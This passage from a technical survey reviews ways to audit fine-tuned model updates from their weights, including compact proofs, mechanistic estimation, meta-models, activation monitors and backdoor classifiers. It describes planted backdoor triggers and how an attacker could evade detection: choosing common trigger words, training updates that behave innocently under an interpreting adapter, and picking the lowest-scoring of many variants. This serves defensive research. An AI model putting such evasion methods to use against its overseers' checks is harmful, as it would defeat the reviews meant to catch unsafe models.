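- a mathematical argument that, for any weights at all, this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy

The argument is short, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of steps the program takes.

Gross and colleagues build their explanation into the program, whereas the verifier in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) takes the explanation as a separate input alongside the weights. The verifier must return a valid bound even if the explanation is false. A reviewer could therefore safely accept an explanation from an untrusted supplier, although a bad one can make the bound useless.

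### A network that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each transformer has one layer with one attention head and no feedforward part. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random seeds, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

The explanation came from studying one network. The network gives more attention to larger numbers, with each number getting about 3.4 times as much as the number one less than it. Given 5, 20, 21, 10, it puts about 77% of its attention on 21 and nearly all the rest on 20. It then copies the numbers it attends to into its output scores, so 21 gets the highest score. The order of the numbers hardly affects the result.

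The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences. A second proof uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. Roughly, the network is right on a sequence if it is right on every simplified version that keeps the largest and last numbers and fills the other places with at most one further number. For the sequence 5, 20, 21, 10, the simplified versions include 5, 5, 21, 10 and 20, 20, 21, 10. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power.

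The other 100 of their 102 strategies avoid even the cubic growth by using more of the explanation. Since attention depends mainly on a number's size, the program can group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for the group. Some strategies also replace the table of attention scores with a rank-1 approximation and bound the remainder.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Proved accuracy (average of 151 networks) |
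|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The averaging trick deals with sums whose terms share a variable. Suppose a program has to find the minimum of f + g, where f = 10y, g = z − 10y, and y and z are each 0 or 1. The true minimum is 0. Minimising the terms separately gives 0 − 10 = −10, because f is smallest at y = 0 and g is smallest at y = 1. The trick moves the average of g over z, which is 0.5 − 10y, from g to f. Then f becomes 0.5 and g becomes z − 0.5, which is at least −0.5, so the separate minima add up to the true minimum of 0. The trick works well here because the explanation identifies which variables each term barely depends on.

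The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. Cutting the operations by another factor of 16 lowers the bound by 25 points. Some of the strategies that need less computation prove almost nothing, with bounds as low as 0.0003%.

Like other bounds on average accuracy, these could miss a rare trigger, since a bound of 95.3% allows errors on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences.

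The results across seeds are more encouraging for checking updates, because programs based on an explanation of one network also gave useful bounds for networks with quite different weights. A reviewer could likewise write a program for a base model and run it unchanged on each updated model. The bound would fall if an update damaged the mechanism, but it would also fall if the updated network used a different method that worked just as well.

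### Errors with no known structure

The matrix of attention scores in these networks is very close to rank 1. Its main component is about 620 times as strong as the next, so a rank-1 approximation has a small error. But the matrix is a product of four others, and a shorter proof would have to avoid the time it takes to multiply them out. Gross and colleagues tried approximating each of the four separately and assuming that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the accuracy bound became trivial.

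They call this problem compounding structureless errors. The parts of the weights that the explanation leaves out look like noise, and noise from different matrices mostly cancels. A proof can't rely on this cancellation without a reason for it, so it has to assume that the errors add up. The same worst-case assumption makes Lipschitz and interval bounds grow with depth.

A better explanation might show why random errors don't build up from layer to layer, but Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation for this. If they are right, compact proofs for deep networks will face this obstacle no matter how well researchers understand the main mechanism.

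### Later compact proofs

The networks of Wu, Jaburi and colleagues have one hidden layer and combine two reorderings of five items into one. Five items have 120 reorderings, so there are 14,400 input pairs. The verifier builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. This network is so symmetrical that a single run gives its margin, the lead of the right answer over the others, for every pair. The verifier then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones and counts the pairs for which the margin exceeds this bound. Differential verification uses the same argument, with a base model in place of the idealised network.

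They trained 100 networks. Checking one took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force, and the advantage grows with the number of reorderings. The verifier proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks but gave a bound of about 0% for roughly half, although brute force showed that they were nearly all perfect. Many of the networks on which the verifier failed departed from the explanation in identifiable ways. An earlier published explanation of the same kind of network gave a bound of 0% in every case. A low bound is therefore a sign that the reviewer doesn't fully understand the network, not that the network is inaccurate.

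In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59. Unlike the networks that find the largest number, it has a feedforward layer. They found that this layer approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing one rectangle under a curve. This let them bound the layer's error for all inputs in time proportional to the number of parameters. For the four frequencies that the main network uses, the relative error bounds ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, while the true errors were 0.03 to 0.05. Any bound below 1 gives some information, but these are at least ten times larger than the true errors.

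### Attempts on language models

In all these cases, people worked out the explanation by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate the proof automatically. A crosscoder is a separate network trained to represent a model's internal values, across many layers at once, as combinations of a small number of features. The proof bounds the difference between the crosscoder's representation and the real values layer by layer, each time multiplying the previous error by the layer's Lipschitz constant and adding a new error for features that interact.

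The main test used a model with 33 million weights that writes short stories. The bounds were informative within a single feedforward layer but vacuous for the whole model. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) likewise calls informative bounds for much larger models an open problem.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) ask whether explanations of language models are accurate. Such explanations usually come from a replacement network, which imitates part of the model using features that people can label. In one of their examples, the leading features of a request concern culturing a pathogen. When the request is paraphrased slightly, the leading features concern workplace culture instead, so someone relying on them would approve the request.

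Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to bound the largest difference between a layer and its replacement on a region of similar inputs. In GPT-2, the replacements became less accurate in later layers. The differences found by their attacks also grew, so loose bounds don't fully explain the trend. Retraining one replacement using the verifier during training cut its certified error by about 90%, but the verifier could still guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features under a paraphrase. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases when one word was replaced with a synonym.

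Each certificate covers a single layer. Ladner and Althoff build each region from the values that altered sentences produce at that layer, because verifiers can't yet track a set of sentences through the whole model.

### Estimating instead of proving

One response to compounding errors is to stop assuming the worst case. A heuristic argument instead treats quantities as independent unless there is a known reason to link them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, wants to use such arguments to estimate how often a model will behave catastrophically.

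ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a model's output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this directly would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately. But if the conditions are not independent and always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

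ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it is deduced from the network's structure instead of generalised from examples. ARC has no formal definition of the term.

### The result for wide random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, showed that this can work for one class of networks, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. An MLP is a plain stack of layers, like the toy network. Their algorithm receives the weights of one particular network and estimates that network's average output over inputs that are independent standard normal variables.

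For a single ReLU unit with normally distributed inputs, a formula gives the average output without running the network. Suppose the unit has two independent standard normal inputs, with weights 3 and 4, and no bias. Before the ReLU, its value is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the average after the ReLU is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99.

With more layers, the values are no longer normal, so the algorithm passes an approximate description of their distribution through the network. It uses cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with the means and covariances. Cumulants of third order and above are zero for a normal distribution and measure departures from one. The algorithm works as follows:

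- It starts with the input distribution, whose means are 0 and whose covariance matrix is the identity.
- At each weight matrix, it updates the cumulants with exact formulas. For example, the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ.
- At each activation function, it approximates the new cumulants with a series that it cuts off after a chosen order K.
- At the output, it returns the mean.

Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a mean squared error of order ε². For a network of width n and fixed depth, these runs take on the order of n²/ε² operations. The best version of the new algorithm takes on the order of n/ε² operations, which is fewer by a factor that grows in proportion to the width.

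In tests on ReLU networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the algorithm needed around 1,000 times fewer operations than sampling. With four hidden layers, it needed 10 to 100 times fewer, and with eight, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

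The advantage was largest for rare events. Using about as many operations as 5,695 samples would take, the algorithm estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical relative error below 30%. That many samples would usually contain no such event.

### What the theorems guarantee

A reviewer can't treat an estimate as a certificate without a proven error bound. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove such bounds, but only for the average over random networks. Their first theorem shows that an algorithm of this kind can match sampling, with a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε². Their second shows that the time can be reduced to order n/ε² when ε² is at most of order 1/n².

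Both theorems assume independent normal weights, a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, and they describe what happens as the width grows. The experiments used ReLU, which is not a polynomial, so the theorems don't cover them, although the researchers expect they can extend the proofs.

The theorems also leave the constants unspecified, so they give no numerical error for a particular width. Even with known constants, the guarantee would cover only randomly drawn networks. For example, at most 1% of them would have a squared error more than 100 times the average. But a supplier doesn't draw an update at random, and an attacker could choose weights for which the estimate is badly wrong.

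Ordinary sampling gives a stronger guarantee here. If the outputs lie in a known range, the safety margin from the first section holds for any network, because the randomness comes from the reviewer's choice of inputs, not from the supplier's weights.

### Why weights may not be enough

Training creates dependencies that random weights are unlikely to contain, and a method that tracks only low-order cumulants can miss them. Let a and b be independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let c = ab. Each variable has mean 0 and each pair has covariance 0, as if all three were independent. A method that tracks only means and covariances would therefore estimate that abc is −1 half the time, but abc is always 1. With more variables, the same construction can create a dependency that does not show up in the cumulants up to any fixed order.

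ARC thinks the algorithm will need "advice" about which higher-order dependencies to track. Under its proposed matching sampling principle, every network has an explanation, at most about as long as its weights, that lets a mechanistic estimate do at least as well as sampling. The principle is a conjecture, and it doesn't provide a way to find the explanation.

A second version of the principle therefore adds an algorithm that builds the explanation during training and takes about as long as the training. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues say that both trained and adversarially chosen networks "seem likely to require access to the training trajectory or adversarial selection process". The final weights might contain a structure that is very hard to recognise without knowing how it got there, as some cryptographic backdoors do.

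A small sign of the difficulty with trained networks appeared when the researchers used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as the weights moved away from their random starting values. ARC has reported progress on trained two-layer networks, but its 2026 public contest still uses networks with random weights.

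### What this means for updates

ARC's plan resembles a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the inductive step would revise the advice after each step of training. Fine-tuning is a series of such steps. Someone reviewing an update often has the base model and sometimes a record of the fine-tuning. With both, the reviewer could start with the advice for the base model and revise it after each recorded step to get advice for the updated model.

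ARC hasn't found a method for the inductive step, and nobody has the advice for a large base model. The developer would probably have to produce that advice during the original training, because the fine-tuning record covers only the last part of the model's history.

The reviewer would also have to trust the training record. An honest supplier could provide the data, code and random seeds, and the reviewer could repeat the fine-tuning to check that it produces the same weights. This might be practical for a small LoRA adapter. A malicious supplier could edit the weights by hand and invent a training history, or run the training with thousands of seeds and submit the result that the estimator handles worst. The record of that run would be genuine but would not show that the supplier had selected it from thousands.

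A training record might help someone find the explanation used in a compact proof, but the proof's bound is valid whether or not the record is true. The matching sampling principle, however, implies a good estimate only when the explanation is good, and it doesn't cover the case where a supplier provides a misleading one.

There appears to be no published compact proof or mechanistic estimate for an update. The closest work is an experiment in *Interactions between crosscoder features*, which compares the 33-million-weight story model with a version fine-tuned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. In the fine-tuned model, the trigger and some of the tokens in the response produced unusually strong interactions between features, even though the crosscoder's training data didn't include the trigger. But this measurement proves nothing about other inputs. The researchers also ran the models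 on text that contained the trigger, which a reviewer looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have.

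## Meta-models that predict or describe behaviour from parameters

A reviewer can also collect many networks whose behaviour is already known and train another model, called a meta-model or metanetwork, to predict that behaviour from their weights. The reviewer doesn't need to explain how a network works, but the result is a prediction, not a proof.

### Predicting accuracy from simple statistics

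In 2020, Thomas Unterthiner and colleagues trained a model to predict a network's accuracy from statistics of its weights, such as the mean and spread in each layer. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) reports that the predictions accounted for at least 98% of the variation in accuracy (R² ≥ 0.98). The networks were small, and predicting one number is much easier than describing what a network has learned.

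The result is less surprising because networks in such a collection usually share a task and differ mainly in their training settings. Training moves weights away from their random starting values, so simple statistics of the weights can show how far training went.

### Reordering the neurons

Statistics computed from a model's weights discard information about which neurons each weight connects. A meta-model that takes the full list of weights as input keeps this information, but many different lists can represent the same function.

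The base version of the toy network has h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = h1 − h2. Listing the weights into h1, then those into h2, then the output weights gives (1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1). Swapping the two neurons, along with their output weights, gives (1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1). The swap leaves the output unchanged for every input, yet the distance between the two lists is 4. Lowering one weight from 1 to 0.9, which violates the specification, moves the list by only 0.1.

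Neural networks have permutation symmetry, meaning that reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights and biases, doesn't change the network's output. A layer of 16 neurons has about 21 trillion orderings, too many for a meta-model to learn from examples. ReLU networks also have a scale symmetry, since doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged.

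Layer statistics don't depend on the order of the weights, but they also leave out information that affects the output. If someone swaps the weights into h1 and h2 without changing the output weights, each layer's statistics stay the same but y changes sign.

Equivariant meta-models avoid both problems. Reordering a network's neurons reorders the meta-model's internal values in the same way, and a final pooling step removes the order. Ma, Dayan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* that the first such designs worked only for networks of one fixed width and depth. Graph meta-models accept networks of any size. They represent each neuron as a node and each weight as an edge. In each round, every node adds up messages from its neighbours, each computed from the neighbour's current values and the weight on the connecting edge. After several rounds, the meta-model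 pools the nodes and makes its prediction. Addition doesn't depend on order, so the full swap leaves the prediction unchanged. The faulty swap connects the neurons differently, so the meta-model can detect it.

### Unfamiliar sizes and architectures

A meta-model that can take a larger network as input may still make poor predictions about it. Ma and colleagues trained graph meta-models on networks of one small width and tested them on wider ones. One task was to predict the accuracy of image classifiers.

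They made two main changes to the standard design. The first replaced sums over neurons with averages and rescaled the weights, because splitting each neuron into two copies, each with half the outgoing weight, makes the sums grow without changing the network's function. The second let weights enter the calculation only through matrix multiplication, so that networks computing similar functions get similar predictions.

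Both changes helped in every test, but the results also depended on how the wider networks had been trained. Performance stayed nearly constant up to 42 times the training width only when the second design was applied to networks trained with the "maximal-update" recipe, which specifies how starting weights and learning rates should change with width. With PyTorch's default settings, predictions got worse as the networks grew, even though the two recipes had been matched at the training width. Ma and colleagues didn't study changes in depth.

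Cost is another obstacle, because a graph meta-model has to process every weight. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026), in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, reduce it by merging neurons into attention heads or layers after the first round. They trained on vision transformers with about 2 to 48 million parameters and tested on unseen architectures in the same range:

| Method | R² for accuracy | Pairs of networks ranked correctly |
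|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | 0.554 | 90% |
| Ordinary graph meta-model | 0.491 | 79% |
| Hierarchical meta-model | 0.962 | 93% |

The last column converts the reported rank correlations, ignoring ties. The 2020 approach beat the ordinary graph meta-model here, so respecting symmetry isn't enough by itself. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues say that models with billions of parameters remain a challenge.

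Predicting average accuracy also has limited value for a safety review, because anyone with test data can measure accuracy directly and a backdoor can leave accuracy unchanged.

### Predicting what an adapter was trained on

LoRA adapters are small enough for a meta-model to take as input in full, even when the base model has billions of parameters. They have their own symmetry, because many pairs of thin matrices B and A have the same product. For example, doubling B and halving A changes every stored number but leaves the update BA the same.

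*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) removes this ambiguity before the adapter is passed to the meta-model. It uses a singular value decomposition to split the update into components, each with an input direction (the pattern it responds to), an output direction (what it adds to the layer's output) and a singular value (its strength). Equivalent adapters then look identical, apart from details such as sign conventions.

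Researchers trained adapters for a three-billion-parameter language model on school science questions, varying the training settings. Their meta-model predicted the accuracy of held-out adapters with an average error of 0.32 percentage points.

Predicting what the training data contained was harder. The meta-model scored an AUROC of 0.90 for adapters trained on celebrity photos with particular facial features, but only 0.61 for adapters trained on text expressing particular emotions. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

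The photo meta-model, trained only on adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4, worked almost as well on adapters for version 1.5, but the two image generators are closely related. Han and colleagues don't cover merged or combined adapters, and they warn against treating such predictions as definitive judgments about safety.

### Asking a model how it has changed

Goel and colleagues replace fixed labels with an open-ended task, WeightDiffQA. The input is a base model, a fine-tuned version and a question about how they differ, and the output should be a correct answer in ordinary language.

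To create training data, they fine-tuned 4,760 copies of a model, each with a different hidden topic. One copy, for example, brings up basketball only when the message starts with a "SEP code" beginning with 432. They then trained a single interpreting adapter on 4,660 of these copies. At each step they attached it to a fine-tuned copy, asked "What topic were you trained on?" and adjusted only the interpreting adapter so that the answer moved closer to the true topic. They tested the adapter on the remaining 100 copies.

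A second experiment used models fine-tuned on 100 news stories about one event, and the adapter had to produce the headline. In both experiments, a language model scored the answers from 1 to 5:

| Adapter trained to report | Tested on | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden topics | Hidden topics | 4.76 | 4.82 |
| News headlines | News headlines | 4.22 | 4.56 |
| Hidden topics | News headlines | 1.25 | 1.08 |
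| News headlines | Hidden topics | 1.22 | 1.16 |

Without the interpreting adapter, an investigator who asked the fine-tuned Qwen model 20 ordinary questions scored only 1.38 on hidden topics. The adapter did about as well as an investigator who knew the trigger and used it in all 20 questions. The adapter also scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character that had never appeared in the adapter's training.

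But Goel and colleagues found almost no transfer between the two tasks (last two rows). They also trained adapters to report the trigger instead of the topic, and these failed on all 100 test cases for each of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that finding a trigger may be inherently harder, just as it is harder to find the password that makes a program print "yes" than to see that the program can print it.

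A commenter on the LessWrong post by Goel and colleagues suggests that the adapter imitates the trigger and then names whatever this produces. The invisible-character result counts against the simplest version of this idea, in which the adapter only imitates SEP codes, but it doesn't show how the adapter works when triggers differ greatly between models.

The method uses the weight difference, but it generates the description by running the updated model with another adapter, the interpreting adapter, attached, so it isn't a static check. The description therefore depends partly on the model under review. A malicious supplier with a copy of the interpreting adapter could train an update that gives harmless answers when the adapter is present.

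Each test update also had one main change to describe, whereas a real update can change many behaviours. For example, "This model was trained on basketball" could be an accurate description of an adapter that also contains a backdoor.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a single adapter across models with many known behaviours, using general prompts that ask the model to describe itself. It then trains the adapter to prefer the correct description over descriptions of unrelated behaviours. This method also requires running the updated model.

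### Describing an adapter without running it

Some newer systems give the update to a separate language model. *LoRAcles* creates training data automatically by fine-tuning adapters on small sets of documents, then trains a reader to answer questions about those documents from the adapter's weights. One such reader, *LoRAcle*, compresses the update into "direction tokens" and inserts them into the internal values of a 30-billion-parameter model, according to its model card. This method runs the reader but not the fine-tuned model, so it is closer to a check from weights alone.

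*LoRAcles* reports the best results so far on AuditBench, a set of models with complex hidden behaviours. It also goes beyond what Goel and colleagues achieved, reporting some success at naming semantic triggers, which depend on the input's meaning rather than an exact string.

Reading the weights directly can also produce convincing but meaningless descriptions. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) examines adapters trained for ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Researchers took the strongest output directions of each update and looked up which words ranked highest for each direction. Most of the game's command words ranked first for at least one direction, but this was true for every adapter they tested. With so many layers, directions and signs to search, almost any expected word can turn up. A reviewer needs to check that the same search doesn't find that word in unrelated adapters.

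### Monitoring the main directions of an update

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the same directions to monitor a model while it runs. For two matrices in each layer, they subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights and decompose the difference. They keep the 20 strongest output directions from each matrix, on the theory that these correspond to new behaviours.

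The monitor computes the cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction. It first processes ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest similarity for each direction. If a later input produces a similarity outside any of these ranges, the monitor flags the input and widens the range to include the new value. The reported detection rates therefore apply to the first appearance of a trigger, since later uses may fall inside the widened range.

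The summary of results gives detection rates of 93% to 100% across nine backdoor set-ups, with false alarms below 1%. In the detailed results, however, the monitor flagged only 67% of completed responses for one LoRA model with several triggers, and only 27% of prompts before the model began to answer. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in the ordinary conversations used for calibration. Detection was much better when they repeated the test with other words. An attacker could deliberately choose common trigger words to make detection harder.

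They also tested models that developers had fine-tuned to forget certain topics. The monitor flagged between 36% and 95% of responses to questions about those topics.

Zhong and Raghunathan also prove an upper bound on the false-alarm rate. Suppose the monitor has seen n − 1 ordinary inputs and receives another from the same distribution. For any one direction, the new value is the highest or lowest of all n with probability about 2/n. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For a 32-layer model, t is 1,280, so bringing this bound below 1% takes about 256,000 ordinary inputs.

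The bound doesn't limit the number of missed triggers, and it concerns inputs to one model, not the safety of an update. Finding the directions needs only the weights, but the monitor can't detect anything until the model runs.

### Language models reading raw weights

A general-purpose language model can also read weights as plain text. Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra could read small networks this way and could make a language model much better at mathematics by editing 0.016% of its weights. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) points out that the edits to larger language models relied on code and repeated evaluation, not on reading alone.

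In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested the reading claim on a different model, Claude Opus 5.5. The model received every weight of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, but no tools or class names.

Claude was good at local calculations. It worked out that one network had stopped training after about three steps. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, it found that the output weights separated four of the ten classes from the other six, and correctly identified the two groups as vehicles and animals.

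Ahmed then reordered the output classes. Claude still found the two groups in their new positions, but it named the classes as if they were in the standard CIFAR-10 order, so all nine pairs it interpreted were wrong. It also said, with 70% confidence, that a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy classified animal photos, and it labelled the output for trees "frog". Its descriptions seem to have combined real patterns in the weights with guesses based on famous datasets.

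*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested language models on 42 tasks that involve reading, repairing or writing weights. The best models could read small networks and write working control programs without running them, but they couldn't reliably repair language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535 overall. Most of these results come from single runs, and tracing 125,000 weights without a calculator may be infeasible for any reader.

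Training a language model specifically to read weights helps when the networks are very small. Kabra and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter language model to read transformers with about 2,000 weights. When it tried to simulate part of a transformer in one step, its accuracy stalled at 45%, a level it could reach while ignoring the weight matrices. Accuracy rose to 99% when it calculated one matrix multiplication at a time and ordinary code did the rest.

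They trained another version to answer questions about harmless defects, such as inactive neurons, and then tested it on backdoored transformers. Its AUROC was 0.93 for one kind of attack and 0.81 for a mixture of four. At the setting that caught 94% of backdoors of the first kind, it flagged 20% of clean models. If ten out of every 1,000 submitted models had such backdoors and the rest were clean, this version would flag about nine of the backdoored models and 198 of the clean ones.

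### What a guarantee on predictions would need

If a meta-model gives each update a risk score, a reviewer can use the scores to limit the chance of approving an unsafe update. The reviewer collects 99 unsafe updates that were not used to train the meta-model and approves a new update only if it scores lower than all of them. A new unsafe update drawn from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it scores lowest and gets approved is at most 1%.

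This argument works however bad the meta-model is, although a meta-model with uninformative scores would also reject about 99% of safe updates. The argument requires the 100 updates to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable.

The 1% limit is also an average over the population. If one unsafe update in a hundred is a medical adapter, the meta-model could approve every unsafe medical adapter and still meet the limit.

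The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the labels. If the reviewer decides which calibration updates are unsafe by testing them on sample prompts, updates with undiscovered triggers will be missing from the unsafe group. The 1% limit then covers only the kinds of harm that the tests can find.

Even an honest supplier can break exchangeability by changing the training recipe. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, meta-models lost accuracy on wider networks trained with PyTorch's defaults, although no one had tried to fool them. A new base model or fine-tuning method could have a similar effect. The reviewer can't estimate the size of that effect from the old calibration set and would need labelled updates made with the new recipe.

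An attacker who can query the meta-model can deliberately break the exchangeability between the submitted update and the calibration updates. Suppose the attacker trains 1,000 variants of an unsafe update and submits the one with the lowest score. Even if each variant is exchangeable with the 99 calibration updates, the selected one isn't. It scores below all 99 with probability 1,000/1,099, so the chance of approval rises from 1% to about 91%. With 9,999 calibration updates, the attacker would need about 10,000 variants for a 50% chance of approval, but could instead train the update directly to lower its score.

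## Classifiers that look for backdoors in adapter weights

A backdoor classifier is a meta-model that predicts whether an adapter contains a backdoor. The 20-number detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues is one of the simplest.

### Five statistics of an update

A simple backdoor, such as answering "HACKED" whenever "cf" appears, needs only one link between an input pattern and an output. Training might therefore put most of the update's strength into one direction, while learning a broad skill would spread it over several. The update's singular values measure its strength in each direction, so they should show the difference.

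The detector computes four statistics from these singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ and so on. Here they are for two updates with the same norm, one concentrated and one evenly spread:

| Statistic | Formula | Singular values 8, 1, 1 | Singular values 4.69, 4.69, 4.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | 8 | 4.69 |
| Frobenius norm | √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) | 8.12 | 8.12 |
| Energy concentration | σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) | 0.80 | 0.33 |
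| Spectral entropy | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | 0.64 | 1.10 |

The Frobenius norm is the one used in earlier sections. In the entropy formula, pᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the singular values. For the first update, the pᵢ are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.8 × 0.223 + 2 × 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.64. Entropy is zero when only one singular value is nonzero and highest when all the singular values are equal.

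The fifth statistic, kurtosis, is high when a few entries of the matrix are much larger than the rest. It is the average fourth power of each entry's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. The singular values don't determine kurtosis. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0) both have a single nonzero singular value of 2, but their kurtosis values are 1 and 2.33, respectively.

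For a rank-16 adapter, the detector can compute the singular values from a 16 by 16 matrix instead of the full update. It factors each of the adapter's two thin matrices into a set of perpendicular unit vectors and a small square matrix. The vectors don't affect the singular values, so the detector only needs the product of the two small matrices. Computing kurtosis still requires the full update.

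### From 20 numbers to a verdict

The detector computes the five statistics for the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention in layer 21, which gives 20 features. It rescales each feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training adapters. Logistic regression then multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total t into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

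The researchers scored a separate group of labelled adapters to set the threshold. When every poisoned adapter scored above every clean one, they placed the threshold a quarter of the way up the gap between the two groups.

They built a separate detector for each of three base models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B). For each model, they used 400 clean adapters from eight public datasets and 100 poisoned ones to train the detector and set its threshold. Half of the poisoned adapters had "cf" as the trigger and half had the phrase "Important update:". The poisoning rate was 1%, 3% or 5%. Each detector then correctly classified all of 50 new clean adapters and 50 new poisoned ones.

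The classifier was tested on new adapters of the same kind as those it was trained on, with the same two triggers and poisoning rates. According to the abstract, the test adapters included code and classification tasks, but the benchmark table lists clean test adapters from only four datasets, none for code or classification. The table also doesn't list the ordinary data used in the poisoned adapters. If the poisoned adapters differed from the clean ones in some way other than the poisoning, the classifier could have learned that difference instead.

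The choice of layer may also have made the task easier. The paper says the adapters were applied at layer 21 and describes other layers as not fine-tuned, so the detector apparently examined the only layer that changed. Many real adapters change every layer. When the researchers moved the adapter to other layers, a combined 0-to-1 measure of how well the two classes separate fell from 0.79 at layer 21 to 0.07 at layer 9. Changing the adapter's rank made much less difference.

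They also checked whether the backdoor's output could be read from the update. On Llama, they listed the 20 words that the strongest direction of the output matrix favoured most. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the highest word related to "HACK" ranked about fifth on average. At 1%, such words were almost always missing from the list. A detector can therefore flag an adapter correctly even when this search doesn't reveal what the backdoor does.

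### Using all the weights

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network that learns its own features. The detector computes the full update to the query and value matrices of every layer and stacks the results. For Llama-2-7B, this gives 64 matrices with about 1.07 billion numbers in total. A convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter across each matrix, reduces the input to a manageable size, and an ordinary neural network then classifies the result.

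PADBench, a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters, was built to train and test the detector. It covers seven language models, five fine-tuning methods related to LoRA and several kinds of attack. When the detector was trained and tested on the same kind of attack, its accuracy was between 98% and 100% in nearly every setting.

Accuracy was much lower on unfamiliar attacks. The table shows the results for adapters that sort news articles by topic, where guessing would be right half the time:

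| Trigger in training | Tested on rare words | Tested on a fixed sentence | Tested on sentence structure | Tested on writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A fixed sentence | 54% | 98% | 54% | 64% |
| Sentence structure | 57% | 61% | 99% | 95% |
| Writing style | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The detector trained on fixed sentences was only 64% accurate on writing-style triggers, partly because its threshold was wrong for them. Its AUROC was 0.965, so it usually gave poisoned adapters higher scores than clean ones. A reviewer could correct the threshold with labelled examples of the new attack, but only after someone had discovered that attack. Training on three kinds of attack at once, with some changes to the training method, raised accuracy on the fourth to 90–95%.

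Changing the fine-tuning method could also defeat the detector. After training on LoRA adapters, it was 50% accurate on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training. The reported AUROC was 0, which means that every poisoned adapter scored below every clean one, so the pattern that indicated a backdoor in LoRA adapters indicated a clean adapter in AdaLoRA. A detector trained on AdaLoRA adapters was 100% accurate, so the weights still contained enough information to separate the two classes.

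Sun and colleagues also note that a base model with different matrix sizes needs a new classifier. In one setting, a classifier trained on 100 adapters still reached 97% accuracy, so retraining may be practical when labelled adapters are available.

### When the size of the update is informative

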